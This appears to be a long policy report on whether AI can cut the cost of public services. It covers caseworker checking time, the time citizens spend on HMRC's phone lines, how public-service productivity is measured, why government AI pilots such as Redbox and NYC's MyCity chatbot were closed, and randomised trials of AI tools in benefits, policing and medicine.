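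AI agents are getting much better at whole tasks. In November 2026, METR reported that the best public models could complete tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a success rate of 50%. In March 2025 the equivalent was about an hour. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

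At this rate of progress, the three-year calculation looks dated. But an agent that succeeds 41% of the time can't be left to decide benefit claims alone, because somebody has to find its failures. Suppose a claim takes a caseworker five hours without the agent, and checking the agent's work takes her one hour. Suppose also that she catches every failure and redoes those claims from scratch. At a 41% success rate, she would spend just under four hours on the average claim, a saving of 21%. At 90%, she would spend an hour and a half, a saving of 70%.

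If agents went from 41% to 90% in five years, the caseworker's output would grow by about 21% a year, ten times the growth needed to offset the Baumol effect. Checking would then take two-thirds of her time, and further gains would depend on whether the office could safely check less.

The savings also depend on the type of claim. Suppose 60% of an office's claims are renewals that take staff an hour and 40% are complicated claims that take eight. An agent that handled every renewal without help would process most of the office's claims but save only 16% of its staff time. For costs to keep falling, the agent would have to handle complicated claims too.

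Public services may also have less work that AI can do. Bastani and colleagues cite Swedish research that found less scope for AI to improve efficiency in welfare services than in other parts of the economy, though the difference shrank between 2013 and 2022. IPPR's *Rethinking public sector productivity* also uses the Baumol effect to argue for caution about how easily Scotland's public services could become more productive.

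### Work that stays human

The law reserves some tasks for humans, but less firmly than people often assume. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal effects, but countries can allow such decisions with safeguards. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make many benefit decisions, as long as an official is responsible for operating it. A parliament that wants cheaper decisions can change the law, so legal barriers may be the weakest of the three kinds. They are probably stronger for decisions such as sentencing someone to prison or taking a child into care, because people want somebody to be answerable for them.

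Whether people will prefer a human is harder to predict. A claimant may welcome a correct answer from software in five minutes but want a person to hear an appeal. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably still do for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. But Baumol noted that recordings and broadcasts had become close substitutes for live performance, so people can come to accept an alternative if it is good and cheap enough.

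Physical work is the largest obstacle to using AI to contain the cost of the most expensive services. Nurses turn patients over in bed, firefighters carry people out of buildings, and care workers help people wash. AI can plan their shifts and write their notes. If that paperwork were 15% of the cost of a home care visit (an invented figure), removing all of it would offset about eight years of 2% annual wage growth. After that, the cost would rise with the care worker's pay until robots could wash people and people were willing to accept their help.

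## Do official figures count the time that citizens save or lose?

Official figures mostly leave out the time that citizens save or lose. A benefits office pays for its caseworkers' hours, so those hours appear in its accounts, but it doesn't pay for the 40 minutes a claimant spends on hold. Official productivity statistics compare what a service produces with the staff, goods and equipment it uses, and neither side includes the claimant's time. An AI tool can therefore save the public a lot of time without anyone recording it, or cut a department's costs by giving the public more to do.

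### Time on hold

People who phoned HMRC, Britain's tax authority, in 2022–23 spent 7.0 million hours waiting for an adviser, more than twice as long as three years earlier, according to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024). Advisers spent 4.7 million hours handling calls that year, so callers waited about an hour and a half for every hour advisers spent on calls.

The average wait has since fallen from 18 minutes 38 seconds in 2024–25 to 12 minutes 35 seconds in 2025–26, according to ICAEW's *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026). HMRC (2026) reports an average of 11 minutes 5 seconds for April to July 2026, when advisers answered 5.64 million calls, which implies about 1.04 million hours of waiting. HMRC credits the improvement in 2025–26 partly to better digital services and partly to extra funding for more advisers, so automation explains only some of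 it.

Callers wait longer than HMRC records because it starts timing only when they have finished listening to its automated messages, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2026). The 1.04 million hours also leave out about 740,000 failed attempts to reach an adviser.

HMRC argues that if it hired enough advisers to answer every call at peak times, they would be underused in quieter periods, wasting taxpayers' money. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the time callers spend waiting. At an illustrative £10 an hour, the 7.0 million hours that callers waited in 2022–23 were worth £70m. That is only 8% of what HMRC spent on customer service that year, but it would pay for 1,400 staff at £50,000 each.

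Under the Treasury's rules for cash-releasing savings, burdens on citizens count only if they show up as worse performance, and performance measures can miss them. HMRC's main phone target is the share of attempts to reach an adviser that succeed. Suppose 100 people try and 67 get through. If HMRC closes a line that 20 of them would have used, and advisers still answer 67 calls, the success rate rises to 84% even though no more people get help. The National Audit Office found that HMRC expected its reported performance to improve when it restricted its helplines in 2023, partly because fewer people would try to call.

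### Administrative burden

Waiting on hold is one kind of administrative burden, which is the time, effort and stress involved in getting and keeping a public service. The public policy researchers Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide it into three parts in *Administrative Burden* (2018). *Learning costs* come from finding out that a benefit exists and whether one qualifies. *Compliance costs* come from filling in forms, finding documents and attending interviews. *Psychological costs* include stress, stigma and the feeling of having no control.

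An AI tool may reduce one burden on citizens and leave others unchanged. A chatbot can explain in plain language who qualifies for a disability benefit, but the claimant still has to find her medical letters, and she may worry that the chatbot was wrong.

In a randomised trial in the United States, tax preparers helped low-income families apply for student aid, using the family's tax return to fill in much of the form (Bettinger, Long and colleagues, 2012, *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*). Among final-year school pupils, 36% of those whose families got this help went on to complete two years of college, compared with 28% in the comparison group. Families who received only information about the aid did no better than the comparison group. The trial didn't use AI, but it suggests that filling in a form for people can help them much more than explaining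 it.

### Putting a value on the time

Many European governments estimate the cost of paperwork with the *standard cost model*, which the Dutch government developed mainly for the rules that businesses have to follow. It also works for citizens:

> yearly burden = hours per form × forms per person per year × number of people × value of an hour

If 200,000 people each spend three hours a year on a benefit form, the burden is 600,000 hours, or £6m at £10 an hour. Software that pre-fills the form and saves each of them an hour would reduce this by £2m.

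In the United States, the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 requires federal agencies to estimate how many hours the public will spend on each form and to invite comments on the estimate. These estimates total roughly ten billion hours a year. They make the burden visible, but the agencies produce them themselves and usually exclude time spent on hold with a question about the form.

The value of an hour is a matter of judgement. Transport appraisals commonly value working time at what it costs the employer and leisure time at a lower rate, based on what travellers would pay to save it. Governments usually apply an average rather than each person's own wage, because otherwise a lawyer's hour on hold would count for more than a cleaner's.

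More seriously, the formula counts giving up as time saved. A claimant who abandons a three-hour form after 20 minutes appears to have saved two hours and 40 minutes, but she has lost the benefit. Estimates of time saved therefore need to come with the number of people who finished the form.

### A thousand chatbot contacts

Suppose 1,000 people who would otherwise have phoned the benefits office use its chatbot. Each person saves 20 minutes if the chatbot resolves their query, but loses 10 minutes before phoning or giving up if it doesn't. If the chatbot resolves 700 queries, people save 233 hours and lose 50, a net gain of 183 hours. If it resolves only 300, they save 100 hours and lose 117, a net loss of 17 hours. They break even when it resolves a third of the queries.

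The office sees something different, because people who give up don't phone. The next table adds invented numbers for these people and assumes that each call takes an adviser 17 minutes, about the current average at HMRC.

| | Better chatbot | Worse chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Queries resolved | 700 | 300 |
| People who phone afterwards | 200 | 400 |
| People who give up | 100 | 300 |
| Calls avoided | 800 | 600 |
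| Adviser time freed | 227 hours | 170 hours |
| Citizens' time | +183 hours | −17 hours |

The worse chatbot scores three-quarters as well as the better one on calls avoided, even though half of the calls it prevented would have come from people who never got an answer.

Wrong answers can also waste more time than failed contacts. If 50 of the 700 people got wrong answers and each later spent four hours fixing the mistake, they would lose 200 hours in total, more than the net gain.

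### What happened to people who used the cheaper channels

HMRC has had a chatbot, its digital assistant, since 2020. In 2022–23, 66% of its users did not ask for a human adviser, but the National Audit Office pointed out that this doesn't show whether the chatbot resolved their queries. When the National Audit Office tested it with 53 routine tax questions, it found that a customer would probably need an adviser for about half of them, including questions about having several jobs or earning money abroad.

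With the minutes assumed above, a chatbot that resolved 66% of queries would save the public 163 hours per 1,000 contacts, but one that resolved half would save only 83. The test used only 53 questions, and even if they were a random sample, the true share could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower. The chatbot also mainly directed people to existing guidance, and a current language model could surely answer many more questions. But a good explanation won't resolve a query if the caller needs HMRC to change her tax record.

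HMRC checks whether people who use its app or online accounts phone within the next seven days. It reports that 97.4% did not in 2025–26, but many of them had probably only looked something up and would never have called. Others may have written a letter, phoned later or given up.

Completion rates are more informative. The National Audit Office reports that six of HMRC's ten most common online transactions had completion rates above 70% in 2023–24. Fewer than a third of customers finished the online form for claiming tax relief on work expenses. Some of those who didn't finish may have discovered that they didn't qualify, but others probably missed out on money they were owed.

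Most people probably save time online. HMRC reports that between April and July 2026, 87% of people surveyed after using its digital services said they had done everything they needed to, compared with 62% of those who phoned. The gap exaggerates the advantage of digital services, because people with difficult problems are more likely to phone.

The people who lose out often have no good alternative to the phone. In 2023–24 HMRC used recorded messages to steer nearly a third of callers towards other services, sometimes ending the call after the message. It did not know how many of them then solved their problem online. It also closed its self-assessment helpline for three months, which freed 350 staff for other work. HMRC considered the closure a success because it had not harmed tax returns or payments, but the National Audit Office found that HMRC had not quantified the effect on customers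 in its proposals. Some tax advice organisations saw more demand, so part of the work had moved to them.

HMRC estimates that a fifth of its customers, up to 7 million people, could need help with its digital services. Its team for people who need extra support, for example because of a disability or domestic abuse, shrank from 144 permanent staff to 117 between 2021–22 and 2022–23. In March 2024 HMRC announced further helpline cuts, then halted them a day later after criticism.

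Stronger evidence of harm comes from the US state of Indiana, which automated much of its welfare system between 2007 and 2009. In about two-thirds of its counties, call centres and online applications replaced caseworkers who knew their clients. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared these counties with the rest. A year after automation, enrolment was 15% lower in food assistance, 24% lower in cash assistance and 4% lower in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The falls were larger in poorer counties. Indiana's system was much cruder than today's AI. A budget would have recorded the lower enrolment as reduced spending.

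### How statisticians measure a public service

Most public services have no price, so the Office for National Statistics counts activities, such as operations or benefit claims, and usually weights them by cost. It then adjusts the total for quality where it can.

| Service | What counts as output | What adjusts it for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Treatments and consultations | Survival, waiting times, patient satisfaction |
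| Criminal courts | Cases | Delays and reoffending |
| Benefits administration | Claims, partly weighted by the money paid | Fraud and error |
| Tax administration | Taxpayers, weighted by the revenue raised | The tax gap |
| Passports, visas and asylum | Set equal to input | Nothing |

Including waiting time can make a large difference to measured output. The output of courts, prisons, probation and fire services grew by 2.9% in 2023 before the quality adjustment but fell by 4.7% after it, because of court delays, reoffending and worse safety in prisons. Even these statistics measure how long a case takes but not the hours people spend on the phone about it.

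For tax, the quality measure is the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax that people should pay and what they do pay. Adjusting for this gap raised output growth in 2023 by 0.3 percentage points, while callers were waiting longer for an adviser. Long waits would affect the figure only if they led people to pay less tax, and HMRC's research on whether they do was inconclusive.

Productivity in benefits administration rose by 10.6% in 2023, mostly because inputs fell by 7.4%. The Office for National Statistics thinks the fall probably resulted from keeping fewer temporary staff. The productivity figure would have been the same even if losing those staff had left claimants on hold for longer.

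Official figures cannot show a productivity gain when statisticians set output equal to input, as Norway's did for public administration. Under this method, if the Passport Office used AI to issue the same number of passports with 10% fewer resources, its recorded output would fall by 10% and its recorded productivity would not change. In 2023, inputs to immigration and citizenship services rose by 20.6%, mainly because of demand for asylum services and expensive accommodation, so recorded output also rose by 20.6%.

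This convention also covers defence and a large group of "other" services, including housing and environmental protection. Statisticians measured 61.9% of all public service output directly in 2023. In its guide to the methods, the Office for National Statistics puts the share of output set equal to input at 34.2%, slightly less than the remaining 38.1%.

### What the National Statistician's review changed

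In 2023 the chancellor asked the National Statistician to review these methods. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) made about a hundred recommendations. When the review began, statisticians still set output equal to input for benefits, tax, police and immigration services. They now measure benefits and tax administration mostly by activity. In March 2026 they added the quality adjustment for tax and published the first estimates of police productivity, with just over half of police output measured directly. They have not yet introduced a new measure for immigration, though the Office for National Statistics has made it a priority for the coming year.

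In the review, the UK Statistics Authority named call waiting times and customer satisfaction as possible quality measures for tax administration, but recommended that statisticians deal with the tax gap first. Of these measures, they have so far adopted only the tax gap.

The review also found that making life easier for citizens can look like a fall in output. Universal Credit replaced six older benefits, so one claim could replace several. If statisticians had simply counted case files, productivity could have appeared to fall by up to 86%, according to the UK Statistics Authority. They stopped using their old measure in 2018 to avoid a misleading result, and now weight claims by the value of the benefits. The same problem would arise if they measured a service's output by counting phone calls, because a letter clear enough to prevent a call would lower the measured output.

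The official figures are also too old to show much about AI's effects. The latest annual estimates cover 2023, before most of the government's AI trials. More recent quarterly estimates hold quality at its last known level, so they would miss any change in quality that AI has caused since.

### Counting citizens' time without inflating it

A finance ministry has good reason to be wary of counting citizens' time as a benefit, because small savings for millions of people can add up to enough to make almost any project look worthwhile. HMRC says that keeping digital VAT records saves businesses an average of 26 to 40 hours a year, and about 2 million businesses keep them. At £25 an hour, the total of 52 to 80 million hours is worth £1.3bn to £2bn, more than the £881m that HMRC's customer service cost in 2022–23. The figure also depends on how long these businesses would otherwise have spent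 on their records, and many might have bought accounting software anyway.

A department can avoid much of this by reporting citizens' time in hours, on a separate line from cash and staff time. It would then not count the 183 hours saved by the better chatbot towards closing a budget gap, and readers would see the 17 hours lost to the worse one next to the 600 calls avoided. If an appraisal needs a value in pounds, the department can add one and state the hourly rate it used.

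The office also needs to check the hours, which it could do by following a random sample of people from their first attempt until they got an answer or gave up, whether they used the website, the phone or the post. System logs would give most of the times, and a call a few weeks later would establish whether the answer was right. The office could measure the chatbot's effect by introducing it for some callers before others. It would also need separate results for disabled people, people with poor English and people with complicated cases, because an average gain of 11 minutes can include people who lost four hours.

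HMRC's existing surveys can't count the time that citizens save or lose, partly because only about 5% of people invited to take its digital services survey respond. The National Audit Office has recommended that HMRC track customers across channels and plan staff cuts only once it can confidently estimate a digital service's benefits.

Outside organisations can do some of the checking. In a six-week study in 2024, ICAEW, which represents chartered accountants, and the Chartered Institute of Taxation looked at what happened when tax agents contacted HMRC. ICAEW reported that even when agents got through, they fully resolved their query only 34% of the time. Agents tend to have harder questions than most callers, so the figure doesn't apply to the public as a whole. But agents often charge for their time, so taxpayers end up paying for at least some of the repeat calls.

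## Why are government AI pilots discontinued?

When a government discontinues an AI pilot, it loses any staff time the tool was saving. Poor performance is only one reason governments discontinue pilots. Of the six cases below, only New York's chatbot closed because it gave bad answers, and the city kept it running for more than a year after journalists exposed the errors.

| Tool | Purpose | What its backers reported | End | Stated reason |
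|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aigent and A-cubed, UK welfare department | Summarising evidence for disability benefit letters; advice for job coaches | Good examples of AI's potential | Reported January 2025 | Prototypes are meant to be short |
| Redbox, UK government | Summarising and drafting for civil servants | 5,330 users at its peak | Announced October 2025 | Bought tools now do the same |
| NIPRGPT, US Air Force | Chatbot for unclassified work | 700,000 users | 31 December 2025 | A Pentagon-wide chatbot replaced it |
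| MyCity chatbot, New York | Explaining city rules to business owners | Would become the best in the world | By 4 February 2026 | "Functionally unusable", and a budget gap |
| Caddy, UK government | Finding answers for Citizens Advice advisers | 80% of answers needed no review | Reported May 2026 | Better products exist; staff needed elsewhere |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Choosing welfare applications to investigate | Good results on the chosen measures | After a pilot that began in 2023 | Concerns about bias and personal data |

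These are closures that officials or journalists happened to make public, so they can't show how common each reason is.

### Replaced by a bought product

The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the British government, built the chatbot Redbox when most civil servants had no approved alternative. The technology department, DSIT, explained in the government's algorithm register that the Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT and that departments did not have Copilot. Redbox gave officials access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they could use it with fairly sensitive documents. By February 2025 it had 2,000 users and was gaining about 150 a week.

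Redbox's engineers deliberately added as little as possible to the underlying models. This kept Redbox simple but also made it replaceable by any secure product with similar models. Microsoft soon offered one inside the programs officials already used. The government announced in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* that it would stop developing Redbox. It said that such tools often came as part of existing software deals, and cited the two weeks a year that users in the Copilot trial had reported saving.

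When a department replaces one AI tool with another, the old tool becomes the baseline for measuring the new one's benefit. If Redbox saved an official 15 minutes a day and Copilot saves her 20 (both invented figures), the switch gains her five minutes. An evaluation that compared Copilot with having no AI would measure a gain of 20 minutes, and a department that had already counted Redbox's 15 would count them twice.

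NIPRGPT, a chatbot built by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), had a similar history. AFRL's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* called it a "critical bridge" for staff while larger commercial tools went through security checks. It opened in June 2024 and closed 18 months later, after the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which initially ran on Google's Gemini. The closure therefore roughly followed the original plan, although the tool also had opponents. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, the Army had blocked it over cybersecurity and data governance, and some AI companies argued that the Air Force was wasting money by building its own chatbot.

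In-house teams also struggle to compete on price. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) reports that the US government's purchasing agency signed deals in 2025 giving every federal agency ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for $1 a year, and Gemini for 47 cents. Prices that low may not last, but a team of salaried engineers can't match them.

In 2026, the UK's digital government minister, Ian Murray, gave a broader version of the same explanation in a letter to MPs, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). He listed Redbox, Caddy, Parlex (a parliamentary search tool) and Medguard (a support tool for pharmacists) as pilots his department had closed. He wrote that widely available products had overtaken "several" of them, which is more plausible for a general assistant than for a tool for pharmacists. He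 also wanted to move the engineers to problems in areas like social housing and education, which is a reason to close even a tool that works.

The department kept Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations, and Extract, which digitises old planning documents. Each does one laborious job that ordinary office software does not. But Caddy was discontinued even though it was specialised too.

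France may soon repeat the Redbox experience with several assistants. *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), a report by government inspectors, found that ministries were still separately developing their own general-purpose assistants, such as GenIAl, MIrAI and PIAG. The inspectors want every public employee to have a secure general assistant, which would leave less reason to maintain so many.

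### Bad answers and a new mayor

New York launched its chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check city rules. In 2024 journalists tested it and found that it told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and shops that they could refuse cash, both illegal there. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that Eric Adams, then mayor, promised to fix the problems and have "the best chatbot system on the globe". The city kept the bot running, improved some answers, added warnings and apparently restricted the questions it would accept.

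The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to close the chatbot while looking for savings to fill a $12bn budget gap. A member of his transition team had read the journalists' reports and suggested cutting it. Building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, or 0.005% of the gap, and Mamdani acknowledged that closing it would not solve the problem. The chatbot was a tiny part of the wider MyCity programme, on which the city had spent $100m, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*.

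The bad answers helped close the chatbot, but only after its sponsor had left office and his successor, Mamdani, needed an example of waste. According to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), his administration has still kept many of the AI tools it inherited and is expanding a pilot of AI sensors that analyse street traffic.

### Objections that time savings can't answer

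Amsterdam designed Smart Check to make the screening of welfare applications more efficient and less biased. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the algorithm used 15 pieces of data to pick out applications that might need investigation, and an employee then checked them. A council representing welfare clients warned about bias and the use of personal data, and named variables that could lead to discrimination. The developers made changes before the pilot began.

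According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot's results were positive on the measures the city had chosen. But the city council shared the clients' concerns, and the project ended. According to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, the pilot's manager had believed that promising early results vindicated the team's approach. He and the councillors could both have had a point, because a tool can do well on the chosen measures and still treat people in ways that elected representatives find unacceptable.

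Courts can also end a project. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* recounts how a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, in February 2020 because it violated the right to private life. SyRI was authorized by law and was not a pilot, but the case shows that a legal objection can end a system no matter how much time it saves.

### Why a good pilot can lead to a bad roll-out

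Many pilots fail to become a normal part of the service even though nobody formally objects to them. The Government Digital Service gives several explanations in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), its review of projects the prime minister had backed. Departments could pilot AI well enough, but expanding the pilots was slow and took a lot of staff and money. Teams found it hard to show the tools' value early on, their data was not ready, and purchasing rules hindered them. Departments also duplicated each other's work.

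The purchasing problem can be quite basic. Hill points out that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appears on the main lists of approved suppliers through which British departments buy technology. Officials can reach the companies' models through cloud contracts, but their purchasing teams are often unsure whether the rules allow it. (Hill's think tank, Re:State, received support for its research from Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services.)

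A pilot can also produce a good result under conditions that won't exist later. Suppose 20 volunteers in the benefits office test a tool that summarises medical letters, and it saves them 15 minutes a claim. A developer sits with them, answers questions and rescans any letter the tool can't read. When the office gives the tool to all 1,000 staff, nobody rescans the letters, so the tool is useless for half the claims. Staff who never asked for it use it on only 60% of the rest. With no developer to ask, they also spend two extra minutes checking each summary.

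The software hasn't changed, but the tool now saves 13 minutes on only 30% of claims, an average of just under four minutes a claim. The office could restore the original conditions by hiring one developer for every 20 staff, which would mean 50 developers. At £50,000 each, they would cost £2.5m a year, slightly more than the £2.4m the staff time savings were worth before any discounts.

The real pilots had some of these advantages. According to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, the offices that first used Caddy belonged to a group that had helped develop it. They were presumably keener than the average office. The 80% success rate came from these early trials. At that rate, one answer in five needs correcting, so somebody still has to check them all.

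Other organisations can cover part of a pilot's costs. The incubator held one large account with the AI companies so that Redbox users did not have to worry about paying for licences. When the Department for Business and Trade set up its own version, the incubator provided workshops, seconded staff and shared code. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) reports that the department had it running within a month. A department that had to pay for all of this itself would find the project much less attractive.

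Some costs also arise only when a tool becomes permanent. Redbox already had 2,000 users while its developers were still preparing a training programme and discussing how to manage the service in the long run. Letier and colleagues found that the costs of AI projects in France were hard to estimate and often higher than forecast. They also criticised the government's standard method for valuing digital projects because it leaves out indirect costs and the later stages of a tool's life.

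French projects may be too small to get past the prototype stage. The central digital directorate and the ministries committed €34.9m to AI between 2023 and 2025, and the directorate has counted more than 140 AI products across the state. That is an average of at most about €250,000 per product over three years, which would pay to build a prototype but hardly to connect it to an old case system and maintain it. The inspectors warn of a "graveyard" of proofs of concept and recommend designing tools around the work staff actually do.

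### Which results governments publish

Governments tend to announce the early results of AI pilots prominently and their closures quietly, if at all. In November 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions presented Aigent and A-cubed as examples of how AI could support its staff. By late January 2025 it had dropped both, along with several other prototypes (Toth, 2025, *AI use for welfare system in doubt*), and the public learned of this from a newspaper.

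Redbox got similar treatment. The Department for Business and Trade published a blog post on its "promising early outcomes" (Laing, 2024, *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT*), but the government announced the end of development near the bottom of a press release about the success of Consult. A copy of Redbox's entry in the algorithm register, saved after the closure, still described the tool as in use, with plans to extend it. Amsterdam, by contrast, moved Smart Check to an archived section of its register, so people can see that the city no longer uses it.

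In June 2026, the incubator's *Insights* page listed five formal evaluations, four of Consult and one of Extract, the two tools that Murray's letter singled out for further development. It listed none of Redbox, Caddy, Parlex or Medguard. The government may have kept Consult and Extract because they had done well in evaluations, so the gap isn't necessarily concealment. The evaluations also mention weaknesses, such as Extract's need for people to correct its work, and the incubator published five lessons from closing Redbox. But anyone who used these evaluations to judge the typical government AI tool would be looking only at tools the government had kept.

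A small example shows how far this can distort an average. Suppose ten offices each run a pilot and measure the minutes saved per person per day:

> 30, 25, 20, 15, 10, 5, 5, 0, 0, −10

The average across all the offices is 10 minutes. If only the four best offices publish their results, the published average is 22.5 minutes, more than twice the true figure, even though every office measured its own pilot correctly. Any exaggeration within a pilot, for example from relying on volunteers, adds to this error.

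The published figures would be just as misleading if all ten offices had tested the same tool. Suppose the tool saves 10 minutes, and the results differ only by chance because each pilot was small. The office that measured a saving of 30 minutes would be the most likely to expand its use of the tool, and would then probably save about 10. Managers might blame the roll-out for the difference, even though the tool never saved 30 minutes.

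Readers could correct for much of this if they knew how many pilots had started. If they knew there were ten and assumed the six unpublished ones saved nothing, they would estimate an average saving of 9 minutes. A register that listed every pilot at the start and recorded how it ended would let readers make this correction, even if some departments never published a full evaluation.

### When stopping is good practice

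Some pilots will almost certainly fail, and a government willing to admit mistakes will close them. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, has called for a culture of "stopping failed experiments quickly" (Doherty, 2025, *AI and innovation key to government productivity and resilience*). The government defended the closures at the Department for Work and Pensions similarly, telling Toth that prototypes were deliberately short and that not all of them should become permanent.

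Stopping poor prototypes early wastes less money than continuing them. If ten prototypes cost £100,000 each and seven turn out to be poor, stopping those seven limits the loss to £700,000. Running them for another two years at £500,000 a year each would waste a further £7m and occupy engineers who could be improving the other three.

The Department for Work and Pensions has also had the opposite problem. In 2021 it began using an algorithm to detect fraudulent claims for Universal Credit advances, and five years later it was still using the tool despite a minimal financial return, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The department admitted that the algorithm "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and needs retraining.

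Stopping a pilot quickly can also mean losing a good tool. Letier and colleagues found that gains appear only after a period of learning and adjustment, and a small pilot can easily miss a real improvement by chance. Managers can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand what they will measure, how long they will wait and what result would make them stop. *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes the Department for Business and Trade's plan to compare Redbox with Copilot, including among staff who had both, and to weigh the costs of each. That would help the department choose between the tools, which a survey of satisfied Redbox users could not do.

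A failed pilot is useful if others can use what it found. Long Beach, California, tested a chatbot called Elby and found it was not noticeably better than a search bar at resolving residents' questions. Government Technology reports that the city paused the roll-out and that an official explained why at a conference session on failures. Another city could now run the same comparison before buying a chatbot. Amsterdam's years of work on bias in its welfare fraud algorithm also gave its councillors evidence to judge it by. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

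Later tools can use both the work and the lessons from a discontinued pilot. The Department for Business and Trade turned its version of Redbox into DBT Assist, which has separate tools for jobs such as checking advice to ministers before it goes out. Dennen and Chernbumroong quote a policy adviser who found that this check kept documents from being sent back for correction. The incubator's engineers used what they had learned from Redbox on other tools, including a chatbot for the government's website.

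Closing a pilot wastes more if nobody records why the tool failed, or if users lose their work. The Air Force says that NIPRGPT shaped the Pentagon's later requirements and safeguards, so some of its lessons were kept. But the 700,000 people who had used it could not move their chats and workspaces to the new system automatically. DefenseScoop reported shortly before the shutdown that the Air Force had not given them an export tool, so anyone with important material stored only in NIPRGPT had to copy it out or recreate it. The time they spent doing this should count toward the pilot's cost, though probably nobody recorded it.

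## What have controlled studies of AI in public services found?

Controlled studies have found that AI can improve decisions in public services, but its effect on staff time varies widely. In the best of these studies, researchers choose at random which staff or cases get the tool, so the results don't depend on volunteers' enthusiasm. Teachers in one trial planned lessons faster with AI, while police officers and unemployment officials saved no measurable time. Hardly any of the researchers checked whether spending fell.

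Controlled trials are still rare in government offices. Some of the evidence in this section comes from hospitals, schools and police forces, whose work differs from office administration.

### The closest test of a benefits office

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in the department that decides unemployment claims in Colorado. When it is unclear why someone left a job, an adjudicator sends follow-up questions to the worker or the employer. The AI tool suggested topics and drafted the questions, and the adjudicator edited them. Eight adjudicators produced 788 drafts while working through past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it from a random starting point.

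Drafting was an average of four seconds faster with the tool (p = 0.8, meaning a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 80% of the time if the tool had no effect). Reviewers who didn't know which drafts involved AI showed no clear preference. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, and half thought it saved time. It seemed to speed up some claims that were already quick, but on complicated ones, editing took up the time the AI had saved.

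Judging from the p-value, the true effect was probably between 40 seconds saved and 30 seconds lost per draft. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a saving of several minutes, but with only eight people it can't rule out one of half a minute. The tool was also weak by today's standards. Claimants' data could not leave the department's systems, so the researchers used a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that could run there.

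Reviewers preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the department's original questions in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. But adjudicators working without AI during the trial also wrote questions that reviewers preferred to the originals, by 56% to 26%. A before-and-after comparison without this group would have made the tool look like a success. These adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, or taken more care because they were in a trial and had no backlog to clear. Magesh and colleagues did not measure whether the questions led to faster or more accurate decisions on claims.

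### Police reports, medical notes and lesson plans

Police departments have claimed much larger savings from Draft One, a tool that writes reports from body camera audio. The police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes with it and 23 without, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in New Hampshire, found no significant time saving across 755 reports. A further analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year found no significant saving either. A drop from 23 minutes to eight would almost certainly have shown up in that many reports, so the trial is strong evidence against savings of that size in that department, though it could have missed a saving of a minute or two.

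Later evidence points the same way. Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024) reports that Anchorage ended its three-month test of Draft One without adopting it because officers had not saved significant time. The ACLU, a civil liberties group critical of such tools, quotes the leader of the New Hampshire trial as saying that a 2025 study found a different product added 18.5 minutes per incident.

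Medicine has more trials, mostly of tools that listen to a consultation and write the notes, much as Justice Transcribe does for probation officers. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* reports that in one randomised American trial, the tool cut note-writing time by about 9.5% but made clinically significant errors that doctors had to correct. A review that pooled several studies, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, estimates a time saving of 0.24 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a saving of 1.10 to a loss of 0.61. That range runs from a very large saving to a considerable loss, so the pooled evidence doesn't show whether the tools save time. There is better evidence that they make the work less tiring. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors, both tools tested reduced the workload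 that doctors reported.

Doctors also overestimate how much time they save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot without a control group, most of the clinicians reported saving hours a week. Computer logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or just over an hour in a five-day week, even though the logs covered only the heaviest users, who should have saved the most.

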